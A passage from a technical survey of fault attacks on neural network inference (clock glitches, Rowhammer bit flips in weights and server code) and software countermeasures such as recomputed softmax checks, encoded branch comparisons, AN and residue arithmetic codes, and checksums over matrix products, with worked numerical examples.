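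A more general method is to record the smallest and largest outputs of each layer before deployment, widen both limits by 10 per cent, and raise an alarm if a later output falls outside them. If a layer's largest recorded output is 60, the upper limit is 66, and a floating-point value of 10^38 triggers the alarm. In an 8-bit network, the number format is usually scaled so that the largest recorded output is close to 127. The upper limit is then about 140, which no 8-bit output can exceed. Ahmadi and colleagues call the method largely ineffective for quantised networks and say that it typically detects less than 10 per cent of faults in modern, coordinated attacks.

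### Softmax

Softmax comes last, so no later layer can mask an error in it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, used a clock glitch on a Cortex-M4 to end a softmax loop after the first class. A small network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 95.88 to 16.09 per cent. The device labelled most pictures "0", which was correct for the real zeros, and accuracy without those was 7.77 per cent. The accuracy of three larger networks for colour pictures fell from 88–93 per cent to 10–11 per cent.

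For three classes, the unprotected code works like this, with all outputs set to zero beforehand:

```
sum = 0
for k = 0 to 2:
    output[k] = exp(score[k])
    sum = sum + output[k]
for k = 0 to 2:
    output[k] = output[k] / sum
```

Suppose the exponentials are 1, 2 and 7. The correct outputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the program chooses the third class. If the first loop ends after one pass, the sum is 1 and the outputs are 1, 0 and 0. The program chooses the first class, and a test that the outputs add up to one still passes.

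Lee and colleagues therefore compute the exponentials again in the second loop and divide them by the old sum. In the example, the outputs become 1, 2 and 7, which add up to 10, so the program stops. The program also checks the loop counter after each loop, so it would already have stopped after the first loop. The sum test is needed for faults that leave the count intact, as the table shows.

| Fault | Original code with a sum test | Recomputed exponentials with a sum test |
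| --- | --- | --- |
| First loop ends after one class | 1, 0, 0; sum 1, passes | 1, 2, 7; sum 10, alarm |
| First loop computes 12 instead of 2 | 0.05, 0.6, 0.35; sum 1, passes | 0.05, 0.1, 0.35; sum 0.5, alarm |
| A score is already wrong before softmax, so its exponential is 12 | 0.05, 0.6, 0.35; sum 1, passes | 0.05, 0.6, 0.35; sum 1, passes |

The last row shows the main gap in this defence. Softmax turns any set of scores into outputs that add up to one, so the test cannot detect errors in earlier layers.

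Lee and colleagues attacked the protected program once for each of 10,000 pictures. The program detected 9256 faults and classified 7.19 per cent of the pictures correctly and 0.25 per cent wrongly. The researchers attribute the correct results to glitches that had no effect and the wrong ones to the network's own mistakes. The counts support this explanation, since 25 of the 744 runs without an alarm gave a wrong label and the network's normal error rate of 4.12 per cent would produce about 31. The test therefore gives no evidence that a successful fault went undetected, but it covered only the attack that the defence was designed to stop.

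Softmax took 88.72 per cent longer. This hardly affects the total time, because the network computes ten exponentials per picture in softmax but more than 52,000 multiply-accumulates in its other layers.

The published code needs two precautions. Without faults, the loop counter always has the expected value, so an optimising compiler may delete the count tests as unnecessary. In C, declaring the counter "volatile" prevents this. The code also tests whether the sum is exactly 1, which rounding can prevent even in a correct run. In the 8-bit format from the first section, three equally likely classes each get 85/256, and their sum is 255/256. With ten classes, rounding can shift the sum by about 0.02, so the test needs a tolerance of that size. In floating point the tolerance can be much smaller, but the form of the test matters:

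```
if not (abs(check - 1) <= tolerance): stop
```

The more obvious version, `if abs(check - 1) > tolerance: stop`, would let a NaN sum pass, because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false.

A device that needs only the label can omit softmax and pick the class with the largest score. That search is also a loop and needs its own check on the iteration count.

### Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU

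A network that chooses between two classes often ends in a single sigmoid, which gives the probability of one of them. The sigmoid of x is y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When Lee and colleagues skipped the instruction that reverses the sign of x, the output became 1 − y, so the accuracy of a network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 fell from 100 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

To detect this, the program can calculate x back from the output:

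x = ln(y / (1 − y))

For x = 2, the correct output is 0.881 and the faulty one is 0.119. The inverse of 0.119 is −2, which doesn't match the input. This check detected every fault in the test and made the sigmoid take 88.55 per cent longer. For inputs above about 17, the sigmoid in 32-bit floating point rounds to exactly 1 and the inverse formula divides by zero, so the program has to handle these inputs separately.

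Ahmadi and colleagues avoid the logarithm. Their program calculates e^(−x) as the series 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 and so on. The series for e^x has the same terms, all with plus signs, so the program can reuse the terms and test whether

y / (1 − y) = e^x

For x = 1, 1/e^(−x) and e^x are both 2.718. If a fault removes the term x²/2 from both series, the first becomes −7.57 and the second 2.218, so comparing them reveals the fault even though it affects both calculations. For tanh, an activation function that ranges from −1 to 1, the check is equivalent to computing tanh(−x) separately and testing whether it is the exact negative of the output.

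To check ReLU, the program computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and adds them. If x is not zero, exactly one result should be positive, so a sum of zero indicates a fault. This test misses faults that change a positive output to another positive number. Subtracting the results gives a stricter test, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) must equal x.

| Input | Fault | Output | Sum must not be 0 | Difference must equal the input |
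| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | None | 30 | 30, passes | 30, passes |
| 30 | Output forced to zero | 0 | 0, alarm | 0, alarm |
| −30 | Reset to zero skipped | −30 | 0, alarm | −60, alarm |
| 30 | Output changed to 12 | 12 | 12, passes | 12, alarm |

Ahmadi and colleagues simulated 1000 runs for each type of fault in the series for sigmoid and tanh. The table shows the percentage of faults that the checks detected.

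| Fault | Sigmoid | Tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bit flipped in one term | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| One term skipped | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| One term replaced by a random number | 92.0 | 94.6 |
| Six terms skipped | 99.7 | 99.4 |

Many of the simulated faults had little or no effect on the output, so the share of harmful faults that escape is probably smaller than these figures suggest. However, the simulation used 64-bit floating point and a tolerance of 10^(−14) or less. A network that stores its outputs in 8 bits would need a far wider tolerance to check the stored values.

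The reported time overhead varies widely. On an 8-bit microcontroller, the checks added 0.13 per cent to the time for sigmoid and 0.005 per cent for tanh. But the unprotected sigmoid took 9.9 million clock cycles, more than half a second, so almost any check would have added only a small percentage. The ReLU check doubles the time for that function on the same microcontroller. In a complete TensorFlow network, the checks made inference take 56 per cent longer with sigmoid, 52 per cent longer with tanh and 11 per cent longer with ReLU. The method also limits inputs to the range from −3 to 3 to keep the series accurate. This confines the sigmoid to values between 0.047 and 0.953, so adding the protection to an existing network could change its predictions.

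### Encoded branch conditions

All these checks end in a comparison and a branch. An ordinary comparison stores its result in one bit, and a fault that flips this bit can disable a check or end a loop early. Duplicating the branch protects against one skip, but both copies may read the same wrong bit. *Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks* (2018) presents a comparison whose two possible results differ in 15 bits.

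It uses an AN code, which stores a number n as A × n and is the subject of the next section. To find out whether x is less than y, the program computes

result = (A × x − A × y + C) mod A

where A = 63,877, C = 29,982, and "mod A" means the remainder after division by A. If x is at least y, the difference is a multiple of A and the result is C. If x is smaller, the value in brackets is negative. The program reads it as an unsigned 32-bit number, which adds 2^32. Because 2^32 leaves a remainder of 5570, the result is 35,552.

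In a loop over 32 filters, with x as the counter and y = 32, a result of 35,552 means "continue" and 29,982 means "leave the loop". If the counter is 5, the program stores it as 319,385. A fault that flips the lowest bit of this number changes the result to 35,551, which is neither valid value.

The program must still compare the result with a constant to choose its path, and that comparison again produces a single bit. The method therefore feeds the result into a control-flow integrity scheme, which keeps a running number that changes with each instruction. Each path requires a particular result, so if the program leaves the loop when the result is 35,552, the running number becomes wrong and a later check detects the error.

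On a simulated Arm processor, the encoded comparison took 6 to 16 clock cycles, plus 4 to update the running number. A routine that compares two blocks of 128 elements took 5.3 times as long with encoding as without protection, and 6 times as long with six copies of each branch. One pass through the neuron loop takes 8 to 10 cycles, so encoding its branch would roughly double or triple the running time. Encoding the branch in the filter loop would add a few hundred cycles in total over its 32 passes.

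In fault simulations, the encoding detected up to three flipped bits anywhere in the comparison. Four flipped bits reversed the decision in 0.0002 per cent of cases. The encoding doesn't detect a counter increase that runs twice, because adding A twice still gives a valid code word.

### Flipped bits in server code

A server runs its programs from DRAM, so Rowhammer can flip a bit in the code itself, and the error lasts until the code is reloaded.

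Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024) with an attack called FrameFlip, which reverses one branch in a mathematics library that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other machine learning software can use for matrix multiplication. The attack reduced the accuracy of three networks that sort pictures into 1000 classes from between 72 and 76 per cent to zero, which is worse than guessing. Because many networks share the library, the same flipped bits damaged networks of different designs.

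A second network can't correct these errors if it uses the same library. Li and colleagues tested DeepDyve, a defence in which a small checker network approximates the main network's answers and triggers a recomputation when the two disagree. DeepDyve's false alarm rate under FrameFlip was 99.42 per cent. The sudden rise in alarms could still alert an operator to a problem, but recomputing with the damaged library wouldn't give the right answer.

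Software can also compile a network into a standalone program. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes how one flipped bit can ruin such a program by breaking the flow of data or the order of execution, or by turning padding bytes into an instruction that garbles the ones after it. In *BITSHIELD* (2025), Chen, Yuan and colleagues flipped every code bit of 13 compiled networks in turn. On average, 2.88 per cent of the bits reduced accuracy to the level of guessing when flipped, and about four fifths of these made the network give most pictures the same label.

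Chen and colleagues reported no notable benefit from 8-bit weights, although quantisation reduced the number of vulnerable bits by 60 and 66 per cent in two of their networks. It increased the number by 31 per cent in the third, and each quantised network still had more than 11,000 vulnerable bits.

These faults all damage the output, but *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a flipped bit can also leave it correct. The paper studied language models on servers that use just-in-time compilation, which compiles parts of the model while it is running and keeps the results for reuse. A program on the main processor chooses the compiled version for each request and sends the work to the graphics processor. A flip that reverses one branch in this program can, however, prevent necessary work from reaching the graphics processor, so the model produces gibberish. In four models,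 such flips raised perplexity by factors between 287 and 7.2 million.

Another reversed branch sends each request down a valid but very slow path. The four models produced exactly the same text but took 97 to 125 times as long. Qwen3-8B needed 106 seconds instead of 0.85. No check on the output can detect this, and double execution would produce two matching results. Defences for weights don't help either. One of them, LM-Fix, found and repaired all four flipped weight bits in a test, but with a flipped branch the model still ran 184 times slower. These attacks used memory without error-correcting codes, and Wang and colleagues did not test servers that have them.

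### Timing limits and code checksums

The simplest defence against the slow path is a time limit. A request that takes 100 times as long as usual is easy to recognise, but some of the other flips that Wang and colleagues simulated only doubled the time, and a busy server might cause the same delay. They also suggest monitoring the causes of delay, such as unexpected recompilation.

Duplicated branches can prevent both effects. After each important branch, the program tests the condition again at the destination and stops if it has taken the wrong path. One flipped bit can't reverse both tests. *ObfusBFA* (2025) instead inserts random dummy operations, which make it harder for an attacker to find the right bit. This turns a targeted attack into random bit flips, which can still do damage.

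A program can also compute a checksum of its own code and compare it with the correct value. BitShield, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose for compiled networks, does this before every layer and deliberately crashes the program if the values differ. Because one more flipped bit could disable this comparison, BitShield has a second test that uses the checksum but doesn't rely on the comparison's branch.

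The second test measures how far the prediction is from an even guess among all the classes, and how strongly this distance depends on each weight in the last layer. It adds up the absolute values of these sensitivities and checks whether the total falls within the range found on the training data, widened at both ends. If the smallest, average and largest totals in training were 2, 5 and 10, the program would accept totals from 1.1 to 11.5.

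To link this test to the code, the program XORs numbers in the calculation with the correct checksum, which flips each bit where the checksum has a one. It then XORs the results with the checksum it has just computed. If the two checksums are equal, the second XOR undoes the first. If they differ, the numbers come out wrong and probably push the total outside the accepted range. With signed 8-bit numbers, for example, a checksum wrong only in its top bit would turn 50 into −78.

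Chen and colleagues tested BitShield in a simulation against attackers who knew how it worked. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points without causing an alarm or a crash. On unprotected networks, 98.75 per cent of attacks succeeded. With BitShield, 7.48 per cent of attacks on weights succeeded, and none on code did. BitShield detected about half of the attacks on code while they were happening. Most of the others failed earlier because the attacker found no usable bit. Inference took 2.47 per cent longer on average with BitShield.

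The success rate of attacks on weights rose to 15.29 per cent when attackers avoided up to 90 per cent of the bits that most influence the second test. The code checksum also doesn't detect an instruction skip, because a skip leaves the stored code unchanged. Wang and colleagues say BitShield currently protects neither the shared library that FrameFlip attacks nor the program that manages just-in-time compilation. Extending BitShield to that program would not stop the slow path if the added protection tested only the model's predictions, because those remain correct.

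## Arithmetic codes: computing on encoded numbers

The multiplications and additions inside a loop can give wrong numbers even when the loop count is correct. An arithmetic code can check them without repeating the work. The program stores numbers in a form with gaps between the valid values, calculates with them in that form, and checks whether the result is still valid. Unlike double execution, such a code can also detect a weight that has changed in memory.

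### The AN code

An AN code stores a number n as A × n, where A is a fixed whole number greater than 1. The valid values, or codewords, are the multiples of A. The sum of two codewords is always a codeword, since

A × x + A × y = A × (x + y)

Multiplying a codeword by an ordinary number gives another codeword, because (A × w) × x = A × (w × x). A program can therefore encode only the weights and still get an encoded sum from the usual multiply-accumulates. To check the sum, the program divides it by A. If the remainder is zero, the quotient is the decoded result.

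A neuron with weights 3, −2 and 5, inputs 4, 7 and 1, and no bias should compute 12 − 14 + 5 = 3. With A = 11, the program stores the weights as 33, −22 and 55 and computes 132 − 154 + 55 = 33, which decodes to 3.

If a bit flip turns the first encoded weight from 33 into 37, the sum becomes 49. This leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11, so the program raises an alarm. If the first input changes from 4 to 5 instead, the sum is 66, or 11 × 6, and the program accepts the wrong result 6. If a fault skips the first multiply-accumulate, the sum is −154 + 55 = −99, or 11 × (−9), which also passes. A plain AN code catches corrupted codewords but not missing terms, because a sum with a term missing is still a sum of codewords.

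Piuri, Sami and Stefanelli (1992), in *Arithmetic Codes for Concurrent Error Detection in Artificial Neural Networks*, analysed this arrangement for neural network chips. They point out that an error in a weight stays hidden while the input is divisible by A. If the first input were 22, for example, the change from 33 to 37 would add 88 to the sum, which is 8 × 11. (An input of zero hides the error too, but then the error does no harm.)

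A load from the wrong address can also go undetected, because it can return a different but valid codeword. *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes* (Schiffel, 2011) states that AN codes may miss exchanged operands, exchanged operations and lost updates, where a store has no effect and the old value remains. *ANB- and ANBDmem-Encoding* (2010) reports that programs protected with AN codes still produced many silent data corruptions because of such undetected errors.

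### Signatures

The ANB code gives each variable x its own signature, a number B between 0 and A, and stores x as A × x + B. Srikanth, Deng and Conte (2016), in *A Brief Survey of Non-Residue Based Computational Error Correction*, credit the idea to Forin, who developed it for the control of transit systems. When a program adds two encoded numbers, the remainder after dividing the result by A should equal the sum of their signatures. If the program used the wrong variable, the remainder is usually different.

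In a neuron, however, each encoded weight is multiplied by an input. The sum is then

Σ (A × w + B) × x = A × Σ w × x + Σ B × x

The expected remainder depends on the inputs, so the program must compute it with a second dot product, Σ B × x. If the three weights have the signatures 1, 2 and 3, their encoded values are 34, −20 and 58. The main sum is 136 − 140 + 58 = 54, and the signature sum is 4 + 14 + 3 = 21. The difference is 33, a multiple of 11, as expected. If a fault skips the first product in the main sum, the difference is −82 − 21 = −103, which is not a multiple of 11, and the program raises an alarm.

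The two sums need separate loops because an early exit from a shared loop would shorten both. After one pass they would be 136 and 4, and their difference of 132 is a multiple of 11, so the check would miss the error. Separate loops are still vulnerable to persistent code corruption if they call the same routine.

A second dot product for every neuron doubles the number of multiply-accumulates. The program can avoid most of this work by giving all the weights in a layer the same signature. The signature sum is then B times the sum of the inputs, which is the same for every neuron in a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, all the filters can share it at each position. This still detects most missing products but no longer detects exchanged weights. (It is also close to the checksums over whole layers that the next section covers.)

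Piuri and colleagues also describe a version that needs no sum over the inputs. It stores the weights as A × w and the inputs as A × x + B, so each product is

A × w × (A × x + B) = A² × w × x + A × B × w

The unwanted part, A × B × Σ w, depends only on the weights, so the designer can calculate it in advance. With B = 1, the example inputs become 45, 78 and 12, and the encoded sum is 1485 − 1716 + 660 = 429. Subtracting 11 × 6 = 66 leaves 363, which is 121 × 3. The table compares the sums from the three methods after any correction. Each sum must be divisible by 11 in the first two columns and by 121 in the last.

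| Fault | AN weights | ANB weights, separate signature sum | AN weights, inputs with B = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33, passes | 33, passes | 363, passes |
| One bit flips in the first stored weight | 49, alarm | 49, alarm | 543, alarm |
| The lowest bit of the first stored input flips | 66, passes | 66, passes | 330, alarm |
| The first product is missing | −99, passes | −103, alarm | −1122, alarm |
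| The processor subtracts the first product | −231, passes | −239, alarm | −2607, alarm |
| The second weight replaces the first | −187, passes | −183, alarm | −2112, alarm |
| The main loop ends after one product | 132, passes | 115, alarm | 1419, alarm |

With other numbers, the methods in the last two columns can miss an error. The signature sum misses a lost product if the signature times the input is a multiple of 11, and the encoded inputs miss it if the weight is a multiple of 11. For larger errors that affect many products, each method would miss roughly one in eleven.

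### Time stamps and addresses

A store that has no effect leaves the old codeword in memory, where its signature is still valid. The ANBD code therefore adds a time stamp D, a number that changes with each new version of the data, and stores x as A × x + B + D.

This would expose the old feature maps behind the clothing classifier's repeated predictions. Suppose an activation of 20 has signature 2 and the time stamp for the current picture is 3. With A = 11, the program stores 11 × 20 + 2 + 3 = 225. For the next picture the time stamp is 4, so the remainder after dividing by 11 should be 6, but the old value still gives 5. The time stamps can repeat after a few pictures, as long as consecutive pictures have different ones.

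Signatures slow ordinary programs considerably. Schilling and Nasahl (2018), in *Pointing in the Right Direction*, put the extra running time of ANB codes at 90 per cent on average, on top of the AN code's own overhead. They instead protect memory addresses with a modified RISC-V processor that keeps check digits in the unused upper bits of each address and links every stored value to its address. A load from the wrong address then returns an invalid codeword. This adds about 7 per cent to the running time and 10 per cent to the code size, but it requires a new processor.

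### Residue codes

A residue code leaves the number unchanged and stores its remainder beside it. With modulus 11, the weights 3, −2 and 5 have the residues 3, 9 and 5. The program computes the neuron as usual and again with the residues, which gives 3 × 4 + 9 × 7 + 5 × 1 = 80. Dividing 80 by 11 leaves a remainder of 3, which matches the ordinary sum of 3.

If the first product is missing from the ordinary sum, the result is −9, whose remainder is 2, and the program raises an alarm. The check also detects a change in the first weight from 3 to 7 in memory, because the sum becomes 19, whose remainder is 8. If the inputs also have stored residues, the code detects a corrupted input as well. As with signatures, the two calculations need separate loops, because an early exit from a shared loop would affect both.

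This takes about as many multiply-accumulates as running the neuron twice, but it also covers persistent data corruption. Unlike the AN code, it lets the program use the weights without decoding them and needs no extra room in the main accumulator.

A simple residue code is guaranteed to detect only a single flipped bit. Schilling and Nasahl give the example of the numbers 0 and 1, whose residues are also 0 and 1. Flipping the lowest bit of both the number and its residue turns one valid pair into the other. Using several moduli strengthens the code because each one adds another residue that would have to change.

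### Choosing A

If a fault replaces a codeword with a random number, the chance that the new number is a multiple of A is about 1/A. The code would miss 9 per cent of such errors with A = 11 and 0.0016 per cent with A = 63,877, the value used for the encoded branches in the previous section. A larger A therefore detects more of these errors, but the accumulator limits its size.

The product of an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit activation can be as large as 127 × 128 = 16,256, so 1000 products can add up to about 16.3 million. A signed 32-bit accumulator holds numbers up to about 2147 million, which is 132 times as much. This leaves about 7 bits for A. The neurons with 2352 inputs in the clothing classifier leave room only for values up to 56. If the program encodes the inputs too, A² has to fit, and the limit for 1000 products is A = 11. (A designer who adds up the actual weights of each neuron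 will often find more room, since few neurons have weights that are all at the maximum.)

A larger A is not always better, because real faults often flip particular bits instead of producing random numbers. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Software-based Soft-Error Mitigation Using AN-Codes*, Hoffmann, Ulbrich and colleagues compared the codewords of all 16-bit numbers for every 16-bit value of A. With A = 58,368, some codewords differ in only two bits, but with A = 58,659, any two differ in at least six, so the code detects up to five flipped bits. Earlier work had recommended prime values of A, but none of the five values that reach this six-bit minimum is prime.

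In the example with A = 11, the encoded weight 33 is 100001 in binary. If both ones flip to zero, the stored weight becomes 0 and the sum is −99 again. Because 0 is a valid codeword, the error goes undetected. Two flips are enough because 33 is both a multiple of 11 and the sum of two powers of two.

For a sum of 1000 products, A = 131 is better than A = 127, which misses some pairs of flips seven positions apart because 127 = 128 − 1. With A = 131, flipping one or two bits in a 32-bit codeword never changes its value by a multiple of A, so the code detects every such error. Because 131 is prime and larger than any 8-bit activation, such an error in a weight also remains detectable after multiplication by a non-zero activation, provided that the sum doesn't overflow.

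The program should also check that the decoded number is within the permitted range, because some multiples of A fit in the computer's word but decode to numbers outside that range. For A = 251, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a range check reduced the share of double-bit errors that went undetected from about 1.3 per cent to less than 0.0015 per cent.

They then used the code in a small program that takes a majority vote over three encoded values. Single flipped bits in the instructions, registers and program counter caused 1409 silent data corruptions in an ordinary voter. After the researchers fixed several weaknesses, the encoded voter had none, but it needed 92 instructions instead of 38. One weakness, similar to the old feature maps in the clothing classifier, was that a wrong jump could skip the vote and return a valid codeword left in a register. The program now clears the registers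 first.

The choice of A mattered here too. Hoffmann and colleagues tested 120,720 double-bit errors in the voter's registers. With A = 58,659, the voter detected every error that would have affected its result, while with A = 58,368 it missed 77. These tests used a voter and much larger values of A, so we can't infer from them the detection rate for a neural network with A = 131.

### The cost of encoded weights

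An 8-bit weight multiplied by 131 needs 16 bits, so encoding roughly doubles the memory for the weights. The clothing classifier's weights grow from 70 KB to about 140 KB, which still fits in the board's 512 KB of flash. Networks that already fill most of the flash would not fit once encoded.

The multiplications may not become slower, because SMLAD, the Cortex-M4's two-lane multiply-accumulate instruction, already takes 16-bit numbers. The program has to load more bytes, but it no longer has to expand each weight from 8 to 16 bits.

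Checking the sum normally requires a division, which is slow on many processors. The project site brics-db describes a faster method for odd A. This method multiplies the codeword by the modular inverse of A, a number whose product with A wraps around to 1 in the register. In an 8-bit register, which wraps around at 256, the inverse of 11 is 163 because 11 × 163 = 1793 = 7 × 256 + 1.

| Sum | Sum × 163 | Value left in the 8-bit register | Check |
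| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 | 5379 | 3 | Valid, decodes to 3 |
| 49 | 7987 | 51 | Alarm, because the largest valid result is 23 |

One multiplication decodes the number, and a range check detects the error. The same method works in a 32-bit register with a different inverse. The classifier produces about 34,500 outputs per picture from 3 million products, so the program would run this check once for every 87 products on average.

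### Rescaling, ReLU and softmax

The layer next scales its sum down to 8 bits, which doesn't preserve the code. Suppose the sum is 3210 and the scale factor is 1/64. The unencoded result is 50.2, which the program rounds to 50. With A = 11, the encoded sum is 35,310, and dividing it by 64 gives 551.7. Neither 551 nor 552 is a multiple of 11, so rounding would cause a false alarm. The program therefore has to check and decode the sum before rescaling it, or use a special routine that gives a valid codeword.

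ReLU is easier to compute on codewords, because multiplying by a positive A doesn't change a number's sign. The program can replace negative codewords with zero and leave the others alone. Both outcomes are valid codewords, so the code can't detect a fault that replaces a positive value with zero or leaves a negative one in place. Max pooling has the same problem, because every value it compares is a valid codeword. The encoded comparison from the previous section can protect these decisions, but it takes extra time for each value.

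Softmax needs exponentials and divisions. Schiffel knows of no arithmetic code that supports floating-point numbers directly, so the program has to decode the scores or emulate the calculation with encoded integers. Lee and colleagues check softmax by recomputing the exponentials and testing the sum, which would probably be simpler.

The code provides no protection between decoding and the next encoding. If a flipped bit changes an activation from 50 to 18 during rescaling, the program encodes the wrong value as 11 × 18 = 198, which passes every later check. If only the weights are encoded, the activations also remain unprotected in memory until the next layer reads them.

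Piuri and colleagues suggest combining the activation function with the encoding. For an 8-bit sigmoid, a program could use a table with 256 entries, each stored as a codeword. This removes the separate encoding step and lets the code detect most bit errors in the entries, but reading the wrong entry still gives a valid codeword.

Another option is to repeat only the unprotected steps and compare the results. This usually adds little work, because a layer rescales each sum only once, after adding all its products. The added work is proportionally largest in the classifier's first convolutional layer, where each output has only nine products.

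### Tests on neural networks

Few, if any, published tests from 2025 or 2026 seem to run AN or residue codes in software on a quantised network. The closest work uses special hardware. *Leveraging Residue Number System for Designing High-Precision Analog Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) adds redundant residues to detect and correct errors in the noisy results of analog chips.

*On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an AN code for chips that multiply inside the memory. A circuit uses the remainder to look up a correction and adds it to the result. In the neuron above, the damaged weight 37 leaves a remainder of 4, so subtracting 4 would restore 33. This works only if each likely error leaves a different remainder, and an unexpected error may be corrected wrongly.

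Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, repair damaged 8-bit weights using redundancy in the stored weights rather than an arithmetic code. They train the network so that its weights follow a pattern from which the program can reconstruct damaged values.

The running time of an AN-coded network on a microcontroller is therefore unknown. With one check for every 87 products, the overhead is probably modest if only the weights are encoded. Encoding the inputs as well would add more overhead, since every layer would also have to encode its outputs and store them in 16 bits.

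### Looking up results in tables

Software can also use codes that don't preserve sums or products. It then replaces each operation with a table that contains the encoded result for every pair of valid inputs and an error value for every other pair. With 8-bit codewords, each table has 256 × 256 = 65,536 one-byte entries.

In *SNIFF*, Breier and colleagues estimate the cost for a multiplication on an 8-bit AVR microcontroller.

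| Step | Ordinary multiplication | Table-based multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set three registers to a known value | None | 3 cycles |
| Load two operands | 2 cycles | 2 cycles |
| Multiply or look up the result | 2 cycles | 2 cycles |
| Total | 4 cycles | 7 cycles |

The table-based version takes 75 per cent more time and needs a 65 kB table for each type of operation, such as multiplication or addition. One table would fill half the working memory of the Cortex-M4 board used for the clothing classifier, or an eighth of its flash.

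Setting the registers first protects against skipped instructions. If a fault skips a load, the register keeps its preset value, and the table returns an error as long as that value is not a codeword. If a fault skips the lookup, the output register also keeps its preset value.

Breier and colleagues say that the method detects any number of non-consecutive skips in one run but does not cover consecutive skips. A long skip could remove both the preset and the load, leaving an old codeword in the register. The order of the instructions also seems to matter, because if the program presets all three registers before it loads anything, as in the estimate, two separate skips could remove the preset and the load of the same register. Placing each preset directly before its load would make those two skips consecutive.

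These figures are estimates for one operation, and they are probably too low for an 8-bit network. If all 256 values of a byte are valid weights, an 8-bit codeword has no room for redundancy. Longer codewords need much larger tables, with 16.8 million entries at 12 bits per codeword. The product of two 8-bit numbers also needs up to 16 bits, and the accumulator needs 32, so the program would have to split each calculation into smaller lookups.

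The method was designed for ciphers, which often work on small pieces of data. Breier, Hou and Liu (2018) tested it on the block cipher PRESENT in *On Evaluating Fault Resilient Encoding Schemes in Software*. In a neural network, the tables would suit small fixed-point operations better than long sums.

### Codes across a layer's outputs

The codes described so far protect individual numbers. *Safe Use of Neural Networks* (Redinbo, 2023) instead adds check values that combine several outputs of a layer. The program computes these values once from the outputs and once directly from the inputs, then compares the two results.

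For example, suppose one neuron has the weights 3, −2 and 5 from above, and a second has the weights 1, 0 and 4. For the inputs 4, 7 and 1, their sums are 3 and 8. If the check value is the first sum plus twice the second, it equals 3 + 2 × 8 = 19. The designer can combine the weights in the same way beforehand, which gives 5, −2 and 13. Applying these to the inputs also gives 20 − 14 + 13 = 19. If a fault in the second neuron changes its sum to 9, the check value from the outputs becomes 21, which no longer matches the 19 from the combined weights.

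Redinbo uses convolutional codes, which are unrelated to convolutional layers. Each group of check values covers a short section of the outputs, so the method can cover a long list of outputs without making each check value depend on all of them. Neighbouring sections overlap, so an error in one output can affect several groups. The coefficients come from the discrete Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies.

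The four codes in the simulations used 36 to 60 check values for layers with 96 to 132 outputs. Predicting these values from the inputs takes 30 to 50 per cent as many multiplications as the layer itself. The program also calculates the check values from the outputs, which adds less work because each section is short. Comparing the two sets of values requires a small tolerance for rounding.

ReLU and other activation functions break the linear relationship between inputs and outputs, so they need a separate check. For tanh, Redinbo predicts the check values with an approximation. For inputs between −1 and 1, it uses a series that begins x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15, and outside this interval it uses constant values over several ranges. The approximation is so coarse that the tolerance had to be ten times as large as for the weights. Such a series doesn't work at zero for ReLU, which has a corner there.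 If the program reads the activation function from a table, Redinbo suggests looking up each value twice.

In the simulations, the codes detected the errors in every run when each weight had a 0.1 to 10 per cent chance of being wrong. They began to miss errors when this chance rose above 50 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent, a layer with 132 inputs and 132 outputs has about 17 wrong weights per run, so the simulations barely test whether the codes detect a single small error close to the tolerance. Redinbo also used random inputs and random errors, not a trained network or an adversary who chooses which numbers to change.

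## Checksums over matrix products and convolutions

Redinbo's codes need dozens of check values for each layer, but a single value is enough to detect most arithmetic errors. Huang and Abraham introduced this kind of check, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, for matrix products in 1984. It suits fully connected layers because they multiply a matrix of weights by a list of inputs, and it also works for convolutions.

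### The checksum test

A fully connected layer computes

o = Wd

where W has one row of weights for each neuron, d is the list of inputs and o is the list of sums before rescaling. The designer chooses a list of multipliers v, one for each neuron. Multiplying both sides by v, written as a row vᵀ, gives

vᵀo = vᵀ(Wd) = (vᵀW)d

The left side is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs. On the right, vᵀW holds one weighted sum for each column of W. The designer calculates these sums in advance and stores them with the weights.

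Suppose three neurons have the weights (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the inputs are 2 and 1. The outputs are 4, 10 and 16. If all the multipliers are 1, the outputs add up to 30. The stored column sums are 9 and 12, so the predicted total is also 9 × 2 + 12 × 1 = 30. The table shows what happens after various faults, assuming the program cleared the output buffer first.

| Fault | Outputs | Sum | Prediction | Check |
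| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4, 10, 16 | 30 | 30 | Passes, correct |
| The loop over the neurons ends after the first | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 30 | Alarm |
| The first product of the second neuron is missing | 4, 4, 16 | 24 | 30 | Alarm |
| The weight 3 becomes 7 after the designer stored the column sums | 4, 18, 16 | 38 | 30 | Alarm |
| The input 2 becomes 3 before both calculations | 5, 13, 21 | 39 | 39 | Passes, wrong |
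| One output is 2 too high and another 2 too low | 6, 8, 16 | 30 | 30 | Passes, wrong |
| Corrupted code ends every loop over products after one pass, including the loop for the prediction | 2, 6, 10 | 18 | 18 | Passes, wrong |

A single comparison detects an early exit, a lost product or a changed weight. A checksum over the stored weights alone, described in the next section, would detect only the changed weight. If a separate copy of the loop computes the prediction, the code corruption in the last row leaves the prediction at 30, and the program raises an alarm.

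Old data in the buffer rarely hides an early exit. If the inputs to the last inference were 1 and 1, it left 3, 7 and 11 in the buffer. After the early exit, the buffer holds 4, 7 and 11, which add up to 22.

If each neuron's sum starts from a bias, the program adds the weighted sum of the biases to the prediction. In integer arithmetic the two sides then match exactly, even if they overflow, because both wrap around in the same way.

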